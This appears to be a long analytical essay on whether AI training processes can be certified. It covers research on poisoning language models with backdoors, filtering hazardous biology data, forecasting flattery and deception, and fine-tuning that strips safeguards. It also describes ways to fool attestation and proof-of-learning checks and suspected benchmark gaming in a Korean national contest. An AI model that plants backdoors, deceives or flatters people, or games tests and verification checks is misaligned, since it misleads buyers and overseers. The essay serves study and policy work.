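*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch and gave each one 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These were designed to plant a harmless behaviour, in which the model produced gibberish after a trigger and wrote normally otherwise. One hundred documents did not work. The number needed did not rise with model size, even though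 the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. In the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

An auditor would struggle to find 250 bad documents in a training set. The largest models in the study trained on 260 billion tokens, which is 260 million documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. An auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1 per cent chance (10,000 × 250 ÷ 260,000,000) of reading even one bad one, and would then have to recognise it. A process certificate saying that the developer used reputable sources and spot-checked them would provide almost no protection against these documents.

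Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally do afterwards. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. Their models were small by current standards, and planting more complicated behaviour may take more documents.

Detailed records would be more useful once someone had found the poisoned documents. A developer with a complete index of its training data could look them up and find out which of its models had trained on them. Developers in California and Beijing could have used the same documents, and neither a country label nor a list of the models each developer built on would reveal that.

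### Knowledge a model never acquired

The best evidence for process certificates comes from experiments that remove dangerous material from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained without text about dangerous biology is safer than one trained on such text and then taught not to reveal it. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For others, they removed documents that contained at least two words from a list of suspect terms, and in one version a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

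The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology and about as well as the unfiltered model on everything else. On these tests they resembled models given circuit breaking, a leading safeguard applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. But fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text soon undid the circuit breaking, while it had no effect on the filtered models. Even 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology did not teach the filtered models what the filter had kept out. That is more than ten times as much training as other safeguards had withstood.

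Two models could therefore score similarly on a standard safety test yet differ greatly in how easily a user could make them dangerous. With a statement about their training data, a buyer would have known which model was easier to make dangerous. Buyers of open-weight models want to know this.

A determined tester could also have found this out without the statement, by running these attacks. Each took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, which a government institute or a large company could easily manage. A filtering certificate would save that effort and help buyers who can't do the test themselves.

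A certificate would need to state the limits of filtering. The filtered models answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the missing facts, so a model with a search tool might look them up. No safeguard in the study withstood an attack that combined such passages with fine-tuning. The questions measured textbook knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to carry one out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review that shares several authors with *Deep Ignorance*, adds that another team's filter did not work when applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes their filters hard to compare.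 "Dangerous data removed" would be too vague a standard, since the developers of both the successful filter and the unsuccessful one could claim to meet it.

### Vouching for good behaviour

A buyer would most like a process certificate to mean that the model will behave well. That would require someone to be able to predict a model's behavior from its training data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how well this can be done. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested each result for 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception, with 200 multiple-choice questions per failure. A forecaster then had to predict, without seeing the trained model, whether a given dataset would make a given failure significantly more common.

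Leading AI models did badly when simply asked for a forecast, and some did no better than chance. In the best system, an AI auditor read a sample of the dataset and rated how strongly and how broadly it pushed towards misbehaviour. A statistical model then combined those ratings with how often each failure usually occurs and the untrained model's tendencies. Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it did not, the system rated the failure as more likely in the first case about 80 per cent of the time. On a test set split evenly between the two outcomes, it predicted 69.7 per cent of cases correctly.

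An example with 100 cases shows what that accuracy means in practice. About 22 of them would have the failure, the same rate as in the study's test set. The example assumes that the forecaster is right 69.7 per cent of the time for both good and bad cases.

| | Failure appears | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster raises an alarm | 15 | 24 | 39 |
| Forecaster clears the dataset | 7 | 54 | 61 |

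Training on a cleared dataset still went wrong in 7 of 61 cases, or about 11 per cent, and more than half of the warnings about other datasets were false alarms. Clearance halves the risk, which is useful to a developer deciding whether to spend money on training, but a safety certificate that failed one time in nine would soon lose credibility.

A further problem for the first premise of certification is that Chen and colleagues checked their forecasts by testing the finished models, which a buyer could also do. Their study shows that training data predicts test results, but leaves open whether it predicts problems that the tests miss. Their method also worked better on multiple-choice questions than in conversation. When they used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from a real collection of chats, models trained on the remainder gave fewer bad answers in most comparisons. But longer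 simulated conversations with one of the models, GPT-4.1, showed no clear benefit. All the datasets had about 1,000 examples, far fewer than a commercial developer would use.

Screening training data for bad content does not ensure that a model is safe. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data, so a certifier can't approve datasets one at a time and assume that they will be safe together. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the amount of misalignment depends on the model and the training set-up as well as the dataset.

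Process certificates work well when a process is known to produce a result reliably. Heating milk to 72°C for 15 seconds kills the dangerous bacteria, so an inspector can check a dairy's temperature log instead of culturing every bottle. No such link has been established for AI training. Casper and colleagues write that there is still no practical theory of which abilities will emerge from which training, and no known recipe guarantees a safe model. A developer could therefore follow every step in a standard and still produce a model that misbehaves.

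A safe model might become unsafe if it is trained further after certification. Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning can remove the safeguards from any model, and that people have already modified thousands of open-weight language models to do this. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards by accident, as when training on encyclopaedia text undid circuit breaking. If Moonshot had held a safety certificate for Kimi K2.5, it would have been little evidence that Composer 2 was safe after Cursor's retraining. A certifier would have to tie each certificate to one exact set of weights and treat any version trained further as a new model. Companies adapt open models so often that most products would need a new certificate.

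### Tracing a flaw through a family of models

A model's training history is much more useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose researchers discover a backdoor in one release of Alibaba's Qwen. Of the 46 Nvidia Nemotron models in VAIL's catalogue, 27 began as Qwen weights. Certificates showing where each model was trained would not help Nvidia's customers identify those 27, but certificates naming the model family each was built from would. Because Qwen has had many releases, a certificate that named the exact one might shorten the list to, say, nine.

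Engineers can try the trigger on those nine models. Finding the backdoor may have taken months because nobody knew what to look for, but checking for a known trigger takes minutes. Suppose six of the nine respond to it and three do not, perhaps because Nvidia's later training overwrote the flaw. Nvidia can repair or withdraw the six and test the other three more thoroughly, since a variation on the trigger might still work. Being on the list was a reason to check a model but did not show whether it was defective.

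The list could also be too short. If two other Nemotron models had picked up the flaw from text that the bad Qwen release generated, the engineers would have found only six of the eight affected models using a record of weights alone. They would have needed a record of distillation as well to find the other two. How much that matters depends on how often flaws spread through generated text, and Nief and colleagues give quite a different impression of this from Draganov and colleagues.

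If the check takes minutes, a company that knows which models it has and can access their weights doesn't need certificates, so Nvidia should just run the check on all 46 models. Lineage records are more useful when a flaw is expensive to test for, or when the people at risk don't know they are using the model. A hospital that buys scheduling software may not know that an adapted and renamed copy of Qwen is running inside it. If each seller in the chain had recorded the release it started from, the sellers could pass a warning about that release down to the hospital.

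Whether a developer can recall a flawed model depends on how it released the model. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update to GPT-4o had made the model excessively flattering, and it restored the previous version for everyone. It could not have done this with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Users were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues, and nobody can retrieve those copies. A recall of open weights can only be a warning, and it works only if the people running the copies can tell that it applies to them.

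If the same records are accurate and complete, a cautious buyer can use them before buying to be confident that a product did not start from weights known to be flawed. This conclusion is firmer than any forecast of good behaviour because it concerns the past, but it doesn't rule out other problems. The product could have been trained separately on the same poisoned web pages, or have some other flaw that nobody has found. A certificate of "no known defective ancestors" will also go out of date as soon as researchers find the next defect. A better certificate would list the exact releases that went into the model, so that buyers can check the list against each new warning.

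## Verifying how a model was trained, and what it costs

A list of the exact releases behind a model helps buyers only if it is accurate. The second premise of the case for certification is that outsiders can check such facts even when a developer would rather hide them. The cheapest methods of checking depend on somebody's honesty, and those that depend on it least have so far worked only on small models.

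### Signed files and bills of materials

Most proposals start with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter changes the hash, and with modern methods, nobody has a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A developer can hash its training data, code and finished weights, list the hashes in a record and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the developer signed the record and that nobody has altered it since.

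Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose signed records of a model's data, training code, software, settings, chips and training times. A buyer's software would read the record and then admit the model, block it, or set it aside for a person to examine if evidence was missing. The paper describes the design and a plan for testing it, but has no results yet.

An AI bill of materials records this information in a standard format that software can read. A buyer could then search its software for a faulty release in seconds, if every company in the chain had kept its list up to date. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, in several jurisdictions. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only about half of the respondents knew about software bills of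 materials, the older lists that the AI version is modelled on.

Hashing and signing cost very little, but a developer can sign a false record as easily as a true one. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,001 collections of documents and lists only 1,000 of them. All 1,000 hashes will match, the signature will be valid, and nothing in the record will show that a collection is missing. The signature proves only who signed the record and that it hasn't changed since. Tan and colleagues add that a model file with a valid hash can still contain a backdoor, because the hash only shows that the buyer received the weights the developer released.

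One remedy is to have someone other than the developer write the record. Vandendriessche and colleagues built a platform to which the developer submits its data, base model and settings. The platform trains the model by a fixed procedure, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs the result. The developer can't run its own code on the platform's machines, so it can't secretly add a step. In tests, the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files it had recorded, and it barely slowed training.

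Developers would lose a lot of freedom on such a platform. The prototype can only train models that classify things or predict numbers from tables and images, using procedures approved in advance. Cursor could not have used it for the reinforcement learning behind Composer 2. Buyers also have to trust whoever runs the platform, which is why Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency might back it. The platform also doesn't record where data came from before it was uploaded. If a developer uploads text that it took from a rival's chatbot, the platform will record the text's hash correctly but not its source.

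### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation relies on trust in a machine instead of a person. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a processor or security chip. When the computer starts, the chip hashes the software that loads. Training then runs in a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. When training ends, the chip signs a statement that this software, given this data, produced these weights, and a buyer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key. AICert, one of the systems Vandendriessche and colleagues review, produces such statements for fine-tuning, but only inside one prepared software package.

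If the hardware is sound, this proves much more than a developer's own signature. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that it ties developers to particular chips, adds cost and assumes nearly perfect security, while researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from Intel's protected areas. The developer is also unusually well placed to attack the system, because it owns the computers and can open them up. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept the memory traffic of recent Intel and AMD servers and recover the keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key could sign a convincing statement about a training run that never took place.

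*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. Trying to open the enclosure would wipe the signing key. The second processors in a data centre could pool their records to support a statement such as "this model was trained with less than a certain amount of computing", without revealing anything else about the model.

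Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. They also want independent parties to be able to inspect the design and monitor the supply chain, since a buyer who distrusts the developer may distrust the chipmaker too. In April 2025, when they wrote, the secure modes of existing AI chips did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, which include all large training runs. New hardware also can't provide evidence about training that has already happened, so a buyer who wanted to know how Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 would need some other kind of evidence.

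### Repeating part of the training

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, which uses the training run itself as evidence. The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and records which data and settings it used in between. A verifier chooses an interval, loads the checkpoint from its start, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the outcome with the next saved checkpoint. The interval passes if

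distance between the repeated weights and the saved weights < δ,

where δ is a small tolerance. The verifier needs some tolerance because chips may add up numbers in a slightly different order each time, so even an honest repeat won't match exactly. Jia and colleagues argued that faking a whole series of checkpoints would take at least as much computing as training the model.

Other researchers soon found ways to cheat that took less computation. In 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues altered training data very slightly, so that training from one fake checkpoint landed within the tolerance of the next. In 2023 Congyu Fang and colleagues, including Jia, found further weaknesses. For example, a cheater can claim to have trained in such tiny steps that no interval moves the weights by more than δ, so any data would appear to reproduce the record.

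Repeating the training is also expensive. Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats 100 of them, chosen at random, at a tenth of the original cost. If the developer falsified 30 intervals, the verifier has about a 96 per cent chance of repeating at least one of them. If the developer falsified only one, the chance is 10 per cent, and one interval might be enough to hide the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor. Those documents might not even move the weights by more than δ.

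The records also need a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model the size of Kimi K2.5 takes about 2 terabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints would take about 2,000 terabytes. The developer would have to show the verifier all of these records and its training data, both of which are usually trade secrets.

In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a check that needs less computation. Right after training on a batch of text, a model predicts that text better than similar text it was not trained on, and the advantage then fades. The verifier can therefore test each checkpoint on the data that the developer says it used just before saving it. If the model shows no advantage on that data, the developer probably used something else. The developer must also commit in advance to the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data, so that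 it can't search for a starting point that makes a false record pass.

In tests on small language models such as GPT-2, these checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning that researchers had published by then. They need little computing because running a model takes far less than training it. However, the verifier works from the developer's own list of training documents, so it can discover that a listed document wasn't used but can't check for one that isn't listed. Small secret additions, which a safety certifier would most want to find, are therefore the hardest for it to catch.

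### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove how it trained a model without showing anyone the data or the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment to each, which fixes the contents without revealing them. It then turns every addition and multiplication in the training into an equation, and computes a short proof that the committed data and weights satisfy all the equations. The verifier can check the proof without repeating the training or trusting any chip, but does have to trust the mathematics and the software.

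Producing the proof takes an enormous amount of computing. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented a system called Kaizen and tested it on an image classifier with 10 million weights. Checking a proof took about a tenth of a second, but producing one took about 15 minutes for each training step, which used 16 images. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. Kimi K2.5 has about 100,000 times as many weights as that classifier, and its developer trained it on far more data.

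Even an instant proof would show only that the sealed data produced the weights. A buyer who can't see the data still wouldn't know whether it was any good. The developer would need a further proof about the data itself, for instance that it contains no documents from a published list of poisoned ones. That would rule out only the bad documents that somebody has already found.

### Fingerprints, which need no cooperation

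All the methods so far need the developer to keep records or hand something over. Fingerprinting does not, so it can be used against a developer who would rather conceal a model's ancestry. In 2025 Sally Zhu and colleagues published a test of whether two models started from separate random weights. It relies on a peculiarity of neural networks, which is that the units within a layer can swap places, taking their connections with them, without changing what the model does. If two models have nothing to do with each other, the fifth unit in one has no special connection to the fifth unit in the other. Shuffling the units of one model should therefore make the two no less alike. The test shuffles them many times and calculates

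p = (1 + shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) ÷ (1 + all shuffled copies).

If none of 999 shuffled copies is as similar to the other model as the original, p is 1 in 1,000, and the two models almost certainly share an ancestor. Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. A dishonest developer could defeat this test by shuffling the units before releasing the model, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that first matches units that respond to text in similar ways. This test still worked on deliberately disguised models, and it could also identify individual parts of a model that came from another model.

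These tests need the model's weights. A method that Ivica Nikolić and colleagues published in 2025 needs only the ability to send the model prompts. It flags two models as related if their outputs agree much more often than those of unrelated models do. In trials on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, it found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 5 to 10 per cent of its flags were wrong. That error rate is low enough for choosing models to investigate but too high for disqualifying a company.

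Fingerprinting is cheap because the investigator only has to run or compare finished models, but it works only if the ancestor model is available for comparison. Distillation can also produce misleading results, because it can make two models behave alike when neither started from the other's weights, as may have happened with Nvidia's Nemotron and Qwen. Fingerprinting also doesn't show which documents a developer filtered out or which safety steps it took. An outsider can therefore check much of a lineage certificate without the developer's help, but a process certificate still depends on the developer's records.

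### A process certificate that already exists

Fairly Trained, a non-profit organisation, certifies generative AI companies that have the right to use their training data. Its Licensed Model Certification requires that all the data be licensed for training, available under a suitable open licence, in the public domain worldwide or owned by the developer. The developer must have a robust process for checking its suppliers' rights and for recording what went into each model. Any model the developer builds on or uses to generate synthetic data must meet the same standard. Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2.5, so it could qualify only if Kimi K2.5 did.

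An applicant to Fairly Trained fills in a short form and then makes a written submission. The certifier reviews the submission, may ask for more information, and reviews the certificate every year. A company with less than $100,000 in revenue pays $650 in the first year, and one with more than $10 million pays $6,500. Most of the fee is due only if the application succeeds, which gives the certifier a financial incentive to approve it.

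The published procedure doesn't include visiting the developer, inspecting its computers or repeating any training. A developer that trained on pirated books could leave them out and submit the same paperwork as an honest one. It would risk getting caught, though, because authors and record companies look for their own work in what models produce, and a lawsuit can force a developer to hand over its records. Nobody has a comparable interest in discovering that a developer skipped a safety step, at least until the model hurts someone. A safety certificate would therefore need stronger checks than this procedure provides.

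### What inspectors do for cheese, wood and watches

Older labels show what more thorough checking costs. *Study on control and enforcement rules for geographical indication (GI) protection* (Michaelsen, Hill and colleagues, 2021) examined 30 products from 17 countries for the European Commission, which was considering a GI system for crafts and industrial goods. The sample also included food and drink, and the products used several kinds of legal protection.

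| Product or mark | Who inspects producers | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Pont-l'Évêque cheese | Mostly an outside body | Processors four times a year, farmers every three years |
| Re Panettone cakes | Outside testing bodies | Usually twice a year |
| Wood from the Alps | An outside body | Every year, after a first three-year cycle |
| Grisons meat | An outside certifier | Every two years |
| Swiss watches | The industry's federation | When something looks suspicious, fewer than 5% of producers a year |
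| Belgian Linen | The producers' association | Once, on joining |
| Made in Toruń | Nobody | Never |

Producers usually pay for the inspections, directly or through their association. For food and drink with a GI, the annual cost is generally a few hundred euros for a farmer and a few thousand for a processor. For the two EU certification marks with available figures, it was €10,000 to €20,000 per company, mostly for independent laboratory tests. Michaelsen and colleagues estimate that the EU's food and drink schemes also cost public authorities €93 million a year, or 0.12 per cent of the sales they cover.

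Nearly all the groups reported that their members rarely broke the rules, but some of the groups had done little checking. Wood from the Alps was the only one of the five EU collective marks in the study with annual checks by an outside body, and in 2019 between 10 and 20 per cent of its audits found a breach. Belgian Linen, which checks each producer once, found none. But inspectors visit Pont-l'Évêque's processors often and find problems in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases, so frequent inspection doesn't always uncover widespread cheating.

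A certifier needs to be involved before training begins, because a developer trains a particular model only once. An inspector who arrives afterwards can't watch the training and has to rely on records. By contrast, a dairy makes cheese every week, so an unannounced visit gives an inspector some evidence about the other weeks.

AI inspections could also cost far more than testing a panettone. Motif 3, a Korean model, took about $15 million of computing to develop, including experiments, according to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026). Repeating a tenth of that computing would cost about $1.5 million. Reviewing the paperwork might cost no more than the panettone test, and the certifier would probably settle for that with a company of Motif's size.

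### South Korea's contest for a home-grown model

Motif 3 was an entry in a contest that used many of these methods. In June 2025 the South Korean government launched a competition to develop a national AI model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. Fifteen groups applied, and in August 2025 the government chose the five led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. It gave them computing, data and money for recruiting researchers, from a total budget that Kan and colleagues put at about $350 million. Judges would eliminate the weakest teams about every six months until two were left.

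The government wanted a model that Korea could use without depending on foreign companies. Digital Today reported that the science ministry's guidance required the developer to have done everything from design to pre-training, rather than fine-tuning a foreign model. Koreans called this building a model "from scratch". In effect, the contest offered developers both a certificate of their model's lineage and a large subsidy.

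On 1 January 2026, two weeks before the first results, the head of another AI start-up publicly claimed that Upstage's entry, Solar Open 100B, was a derivative of GLM-4.5-Air, from China's Z.ai. Part of the evidence concerned LayerNorm, a component that keeps the numbers passing through a model within a steady range. The accuser had compared the LayerNorm weights of the two models using

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b),

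where a and b are the two lists of weights, and a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The result is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction.

Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, answered the next day before an audience from industry and government. Digital Today reports that Kim called the similarity a statistical illusion, because cosine similarity compares only direction and LayerNorm weights look much alike in all language models. A simple calculation supports his argument. Developers typically start these weights at 1, and training moves them up or down somewhat. If the weights in two unrelated models both average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, their cosine similarity will be about 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2²) = 0.96, so a score that high is not evidence of copying.

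Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. Kim said that the disputed weights made up about 0.0004 per cent of the model, and that this showed the other 99.9996 per cent to be completely different. But comparing 400,000 weights reveals very little about the remaining 100 billion. Kim also said that the two models' vocabularies shared only about 80,000 entries, or 41 per cent of Solar's 196,000, whereas related models usually share more than 70 per cent. The overlap is about 53 per cent of GLM's smaller vocabulary, which is still below 70 per cent, but a company that copied a model could change its vocabulary afterwards.

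Upstage's best evidence was its training logs and checkpoints, which Kim showed at the briefing. They record how the weights developed, which a verifier would need for proof-of-learning, but showing checkpoints is much less demanding than letting somebody repeat the training. Many AI specialists found the accusation unpersuasive, and a researcher at Kakao, another Korean technology company, publicly concluded that Solar was not derived from GLM. The ministry's ten outside experts later examined all the teams' technical reports and training logs, and Upstage passed.

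### Naver's borrowed encoder

A few days after Upstage's briefing, a similar claim emerged about Naver. Its model used a vision encoder, a component that turns images into numbers a language model can process. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* reports claims that the encoder's weights had both a high cosine similarity and a high Pearson correlation with those of an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. Pearson correlation subtracts the average from each set of weights before comparing them. It would be close to zero for the two unrelated LayerNorms in the example above, so a high value is much better evidence of copying than a high cosine similarity alone.

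Nobody had to rely on statistics, because Naver disclosed in its technical report that it had used an existing open model's weights unchanged for its video and audio encoders. Naver argued that the vision encoder was a kind of tool attached to the main model and that the company could replace it with its own.

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that LG came first with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7. The ministry eliminated NC AI for its low score. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) explains that Naver had enough points to continue, but that the ministry disqualified it for failing the test of independence. Naver accepted the decision and said it would not try to rejoin.

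Everyone agreed on where the encoder had come from, so the case depended on the definition of a home-grown model. The ministry described its rule in slightly different ways. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung told reporters that a team using an open model should have reset the weights completely and rebuilt them with its own data. But in a transcript of the same briefing, Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the ministry said that using an outside encoder was common and that the problem was Naver's use of it "in a frozen state". A company that started with Qwen's encoder and trained it a little further would break the first version of the rule but might satisfy the second.

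The timing of the rule was also disputed. According to Kan and colleagues, the teams had already submitted their models when the government decided that even auxiliary components had to start from fresh weights. The ministry responded to such complaints by saying that Naver had never asked about encoders beforehand. Naver explained that the encoder played only a small part, but the ministry refused to consider this because it came too late. The ministry also promised clearer standards for the next round, possibly with more points for teams that did more of the training themselves.

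Definitions of origin can be more exact than this. To count as Swiss, a watch movement must be assembled and inspected in Switzerland, with at least 60 per cent of its manufacturing costs arising there. A similar rule for AI might cap the share of weights from abroad, but the cap would still be arbitrary, since a small component can matter a great deal. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, proposed testing instead whether Korea had the right and the ability to modify and run the model by itself. Naver's model might have passed, because the encoder's licence was open and the company had the weights.

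### Later rounds and the weight given to safety

The ministry filled the empty place with Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees. In the second round, in August 2026, Motif had the best benchmark results of the four teams, but the judges eliminated it. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that the ministry said Motif had done less well on usability and practical application. Motif filed an objection and asked for all the scores, which the ministry released on 27 August with the other teams' agreement. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, give the scores as follows.

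| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Kan and colleagues criticise the user tests because the users knew whose model they were judging and may have favoured famous companies. They also find the experts' criteria, such as "ecosystem impact", vague and better suited to large firms. Others suspected that teams had trained their models to do well on the contest's benchmarks. The company that runs one of the benchmarks found no sign of systematic memorisation. But 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*, quotes an industry source's objection that this company sees only a model's final answers, which can't establish what data a team used or how it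 trained the model.

The contest's future is uncertain. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reported at the end of September that the ministry was reviewing the whole project and considering a separate company to build a more powerful model. The science minister said the third round would still go ahead. In June, Naver announced its own vision encoder, as the judges had wanted (Naver, *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves*, 2026).

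Safety counted for little in the scoring. In the first round, it was one of five subjects in a set of tests worth 10 points out of 100. In the second, according to *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026), it was one of seven subjects, including mathematics and Korean, in a set worth 15 points. If the seven counted equally, safety was worth about 2 points. LG, the lowest-scoring team to advance, finished 3.2 points ahead of Motif, so all three teams that advanced would have done so even with no points for safety. But a team that failed the minimum standard of independence could be disqualified whatever its score.

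That order of priorities is reasonable for a government that mainly wants to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, but it would be a poor one for a safety certificate. The ministry excluded Naver because of who had trained the encoder, and gave no evidence that the encoder did anything harmful. A safety certifier would have tested how the encoder handled images designed to mislead it.

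## Fraud and certifiers who look away

The third premise of the case for certification is that certificates stay accurate once money depends on them. Older labels have not always been accurate. Sellers have used protected names they had no right to, producers have deceived certifiers with false documents, and some certifiers have had a financial reason not to look closely. Checking an AI developer's records takes time and expertise, and the company that wants the certificate usually pays for both.

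### False goods under a true label

A label that raises prices gives sellers a reason to fake it. *Infringement of Protected Geographical Indications for Wine, Spirits, Agricultural Products and Foodstuffs* (2016), a study by the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO), found that products with a geographical indication (GI) sold in the EU for 2.21 times as much as similar products without one, and wines for 2.71 times as much. A merchant who passes off ordinary wine as Bordeaux can collect that premium without dealing with the inspectors who check Bordeaux's growers.

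EUIPO estimated how often this happens from the records of national inspectors, who check goods in shops, restaurants and markets and on websites. It had usable records from 17 countries, which together make up 82 per cent of the market. For each kind of product in each country, it calculated

infringement rate = irregular products found ÷ GI products checked,

and then weighted the rates by how much of each product people buy. The overall rate was 9.0 per cent, or about €4.3 billion of the €48 billion that the EU spent on GI products in 2014. A buyer who pays €10 for a fake bottle of wine loses the part of the price that the name added, which is 10 × (1 − 1 ÷ 2.71), or about €6.30. EUIPO put the total loss at up to €2.3 billion a year. The true figure may be lower, because some people who buy an imitation know what they are buying.

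The rates varied greatly between countries. The rate was 21.9 per cent in Greek records and 10.3 per cent in French ones, while Slovak inspectors checked 5,000 products and found nothing wrong. EUIPO suggests that fraud is less profitable where few people care about GI products, which may partly explain the differences. The Slovak inspectors may also not have checked very carefully. The overall rate could be too high, since inspectors tend to go where they expect trouble. EUIPO's weighting corrects for extra checks on risky kinds of product, but not for any extra checks on suspicious shops.

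Eight countries recorded what kind of infringement their inspectors found. Imitations, which use a name or packaging that evokes the real product, made up 42 per cent, and misleading labels on products from elsewhere made up 38 per cent. Only 21 per cent were products from the right area that broke the scheme's rules. Inspecting certified producers more often would therefore have missed about four-fifths of these infringements.

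Someone could fake an AI certificate in the same way, by copying it onto a model that no certifier has seen. If the certificate includes a hash of the weights, anyone who downloads the model can check that it is the certified one. Customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, so a hosting company could advertise a certified model but run a cheaper, compressed version. To check for this, a certifier could buy access as an ordinary customer and compare the answers with those of the certified weights, much as some food inspectors pose as shoppers and send what they buy to a laboratory.

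### False papers accepted in good faith

In 2009 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, invented four manufacturing companies, each with a website, a rented mailbox and a phone. They used the companies to apply for Energy Star, a label that two federal agencies give to energy-efficient products.

GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that 15 of the 20 invented products received the label. One was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials said that probably nobody had read its description, because the efficiency figures looked plausible. Another was an air cleaner, pictured on the company's website as a feather duster stuck to a space heater. Officials did question a dehumidifier supposedly 20 per cent more efficient than any rival, but approved it after the fake company confirmed the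 figure by email. Two of the invented companies received orders from real businesses that had found them on the Energy Star website.

Energy Star required an outside body to confirm the claims for only four of the products.

| | Approved | Rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside confirmation required | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Manufacturer's word accepted | 14 | 0 | 2 |

The two rejected products were a ventilating fan and a light bulb. The investigators had claimed that a trade institute had tested the fan, but officials asked the institute, which had never heard of it. The bulb needed certification from a designated laboratory. The air cleaner also had to meet an outside laboratory's safety standard, but officials accepted an email saying that it did and never contacted the laboratory. Four products are too few to estimate a success rate, but requiring an outside test clearly didn't help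 when officials didn't check with the laboratory.

GAO tested only the application process, so its investigation does not show that three-quarters of real Energy Star products were fakes. Energy Star had other checks on products already in shops, and manufacturers also tested each other's appliances. After competitors complained about some of LG's refrigerators, the Department of Energy investigated how LG had measured their energy use. It eventually ordered LG to remove the label from some of them, which led to a court case. The agencies were already planning more independent testing before approval, and Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes the overhaul that followed GAO's report.

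An AI developer's application might include a report from a respected testing company. The certifier should get that report directly from the tester, along with the hash of the model tested, since a developer could alter the report or attach it to a different model. This would cost almost nothing.

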